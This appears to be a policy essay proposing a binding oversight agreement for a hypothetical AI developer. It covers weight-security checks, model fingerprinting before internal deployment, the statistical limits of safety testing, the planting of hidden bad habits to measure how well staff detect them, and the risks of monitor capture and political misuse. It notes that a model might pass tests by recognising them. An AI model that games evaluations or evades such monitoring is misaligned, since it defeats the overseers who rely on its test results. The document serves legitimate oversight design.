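Suppose a developer in Denver has 3,000 employees, federal contracts, and a model that writes much of the company's code. Suppose also that Congress lets an agency require a binding agreement before the company can sell to the government or release a model above a set capability. The second assumption is a large one. CFIUS can block a deal and DCSA can withhold a clearance, but without such a law the Denver company could end the arrangement.

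The company nominates a monitor and the agency approves it. The company pays the agency a fee, and the agency pays the monitor, so the monitor never bills the firm it watches. Two approved directors with technical experience sit on the board's safety committee and receive the monitor's reports at the same time as management. Nobody can remove these directors without the agency's consent, which should prevent a repeat of what happened at TuSimple.

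The table sets out three obligations in rising order of difficulty.

| Obligation | Who checks | Level of access | What a breach looks like | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights on listed servers that only listed people can open | The monitor every month; government testers twice a year | 2 for logs, 3 for live permissions, 4 for attempted break-ins | An unlisted account or copy | The company closes it, reports it within a day and traces any copies; the agency can fine carelessness or concealment |
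| Test each new model before anyone uses it for work inside the company | The monitor; government engineers repeat some tests | 2 for test records, 3 for matching the model to them, 4 for the monitor's own tests | An untested model on a working server | The company switches it off, tests it and reviews what it did; the approved directors must agree to its return |
| Have no undetected dangerous tendency | Nobody can, as worded | 4, and still inconclusive | Possibly nothing, until the model does harm | The parties replace this with duties to search and report |

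The rule on weights resembles David Newman's guarded gate, because an account is either on the list or not. The monitor can also watch how much data leaves. If the weights fill two terabytes and their servers can send out at most 50 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 40 days to send out a full copy, which gives the monitor time to notice. Compression would shorten this. A thief who carried out a disk would avoid the limit altogether, so the agreement also needs guards and bag searches.

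CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that government agencies could help by sharing intelligence about attackers and practices from running secure facilities. But no monitor can retrieve a stolen copy of a model, so a fine after the theft does little for security.

Testing before internal use is harder to define. It matters because a model that writes a company's code could do damage long before customers get it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that one of Anthropic's safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended it by saying the company needs flexibility. Anthropic's risk report describes a review before internal deployment, but the review is voluntary and the company can change it. The American 30-day period is tied to a model's release, so a developer could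 use the model internally for months before the period starts.

The Denver agreement would define a new model by its fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the weights. If even one weight changes, the fingerprint almost certainly changes too. The monitor would record the fingerprint of each model it has tested and compare it with the fingerprints of the models on the company's working servers. This serves the same purpose as matching binaries did for Huawei's equipment, but is much easier because the monitor only has to compare two copies of a file, not rebuild one.

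Since developers adjust their models constantly, the agreement would allow a shorter set of tests after minor training. It would also have to cover the model's instructions, tools and safeguards, because changes to these can alter its behaviour without changing the fingerprint. A monitor could verify all of this without knowing whether the tests were any good.

The public would most want the third obligation, but the company couldn't honestly promise it. Suppose the monitor sets the model 10,000 realistic tasks and sees nothing dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous acts were three in 10,000, the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent, so the monitor can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than three in 10,000. But if the company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, a rate just below that would still allow almost 300 dangerous acts a day. To be equally confident that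 the rate is below one in a million, the monitor would need about three million tests with no dangerous acts. Even then, the result would mean little if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests.

Anthropic doesn't claim certainty either. Its August report calls severe, unknown misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", and rates some of the supporting claims only "somewhat" likely. The Denver agreement would therefore replace the third obligation with duties that somebody can check:

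1. The company keeps records of its models' internal work for a year, and the monitor can search them without asking.
2. The monitor runs its own tests, some of which the company never sees.
3. Twice a year, the monitor has a separate team train a copy of the model to have a secret bad habit, such as weakening security code. The company's safety staff then have to find it.
4. The company reports any dangerous act by a model within three days.

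The agency can roughly estimate the safety staff's detection rate from the share of planted habits they find, as planted accounts would allow at the Ohio genetic-testing company. The developer breaches the agreement if it doesn't search or report. Discovering a dangerous tendency would lead to limits on the model but not a fine, because fines for discoveries would give the developer a reason to search less carefully.

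### How many people it would take

All the workloads in this table are assumptions, and so are the 200-day working year and the six hours of useful reading time per day. The total covers only the monitors at the Denver company.

| Work | Assumed workload | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing who can open the weights | 12 reviews, 5 days each | 60 |
| Trying to break in | 2 attempts, 60 days each | 120 |
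| Following up security alerts | 1 person full time | 200 |
| Testing major new models | 10 models, 60 days each | 600 |
| Checking minor updates | 50 updates, 2 days each | 100 |
| Reading suspicious transcripts | 100 a day, 15 minutes each | 1,520 |
| Designing tests and planting habits | 4 people full time | 800 |
| Total | | 3,400, or 17 people |

If government engineers repeated a fifth of this work and two more officials handled approvals and breaches, the agency would need five or six people. Five developers of this size would need about 85 monitors and 27 officials. Assuming $300,000 for each official, including overheads, the officials would cost the government about $8 million a year, most of the American centre's present budget. If the true workloads were all half or all double these estimates, the Denver company would need as few as nine monitors or as many as 34.

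These numbers are large compared with the number of people now available. Gyges puts METR's entire staff at about 35. Huawei's centre in Banbury had 38 people for one company's equipment, so 17 for an AI developer may be too few.

The least certain figure is for reading transcripts. In Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. At 15 minutes each, reading those would have taken 1,900 people a year, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The Denver monitor would have to use AI too, and should probably use another company's model to avoid using one of the developer's products to check another. The monitor could mix in some transcripts known to be bad to measure how many the AI misses.

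### Objections and replies

Gyges worries most about capture. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges argues is worth millions of dollars. The shortage of independent experts makes the problem worse. Tech Policy Press points out that most people who can evaluate advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

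The Denver agreement addresses the concern about money by having the agency pay the monitor. It could also ban monitors from holding shares in the developer, which Anthropic already says evaluators shouldn't do, and from joining the company for two years after they stop monitoring it. It can't supply experts who have no friends in the industry, so officials would have to repeat some of the monitor's work, as the draft requires. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges gives this the least weight, but it may be the most serious flaw, and it is the one a binding agreement most clearly fixes.

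Inspectors may also leak secrets or attract thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The Denver monitors would work only on the company's machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and could run the model but not copy it. They would need unusually wide access, though, so they could add more to the risk than 17 ordinary employees, who would add little at a company of 3,000.

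Developers have reason to fear delay. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that a model earns back much of its cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. If that period is 26 weeks, a two-week wait uses up 8 percent of it. The Denver tests come before internal use, while the company is still preparing the product for sale, so they needn't postpone the release. But they would slow research. If the company tested ten models a year for two weeks each, it would be unable to use its newest model for 20 weeks of the year. Letting the monitor start on unfinished versions could shorten the delay, but some would remain.

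Political misuse is a real risk. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and that a judge later called the designation "Orwellian". It also reports that the American testing centre's new director lost his job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. According to Tech Policy Press, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says the administration regularly prevents releases based on criteria it hasn't specified.

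An administration like that could use approved directors to punish a company it disliked. The draft offers some protection because it defines each breach in advance and limits what the agency can demand. It should also let the company appeal to a court, and forbid terms about the model's political opinions or the company's choice of military customers. A written agreement would probably constrain officials more than the present unpublished criteria. But the government would still choose which monitors and directors to approve, and a court might take longer than 19 days to rule.

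The objection about false assurance is harder to answer. If the Denver company passed every check, its customers might conclude that its models were safe, when the monitor had established only that the weights were secure and that the company had done its tests. The monitor's public reports should say what nobody could check, as the board in Britain did when it gave "limited assurance" about Huawei. The approved directors, and not the company alone, should decide what to redact. Each report should list the fingerprints of the models it covers, so that anyone with access to the servers can tell when the company has switched to a model the monitor hasn't tested.
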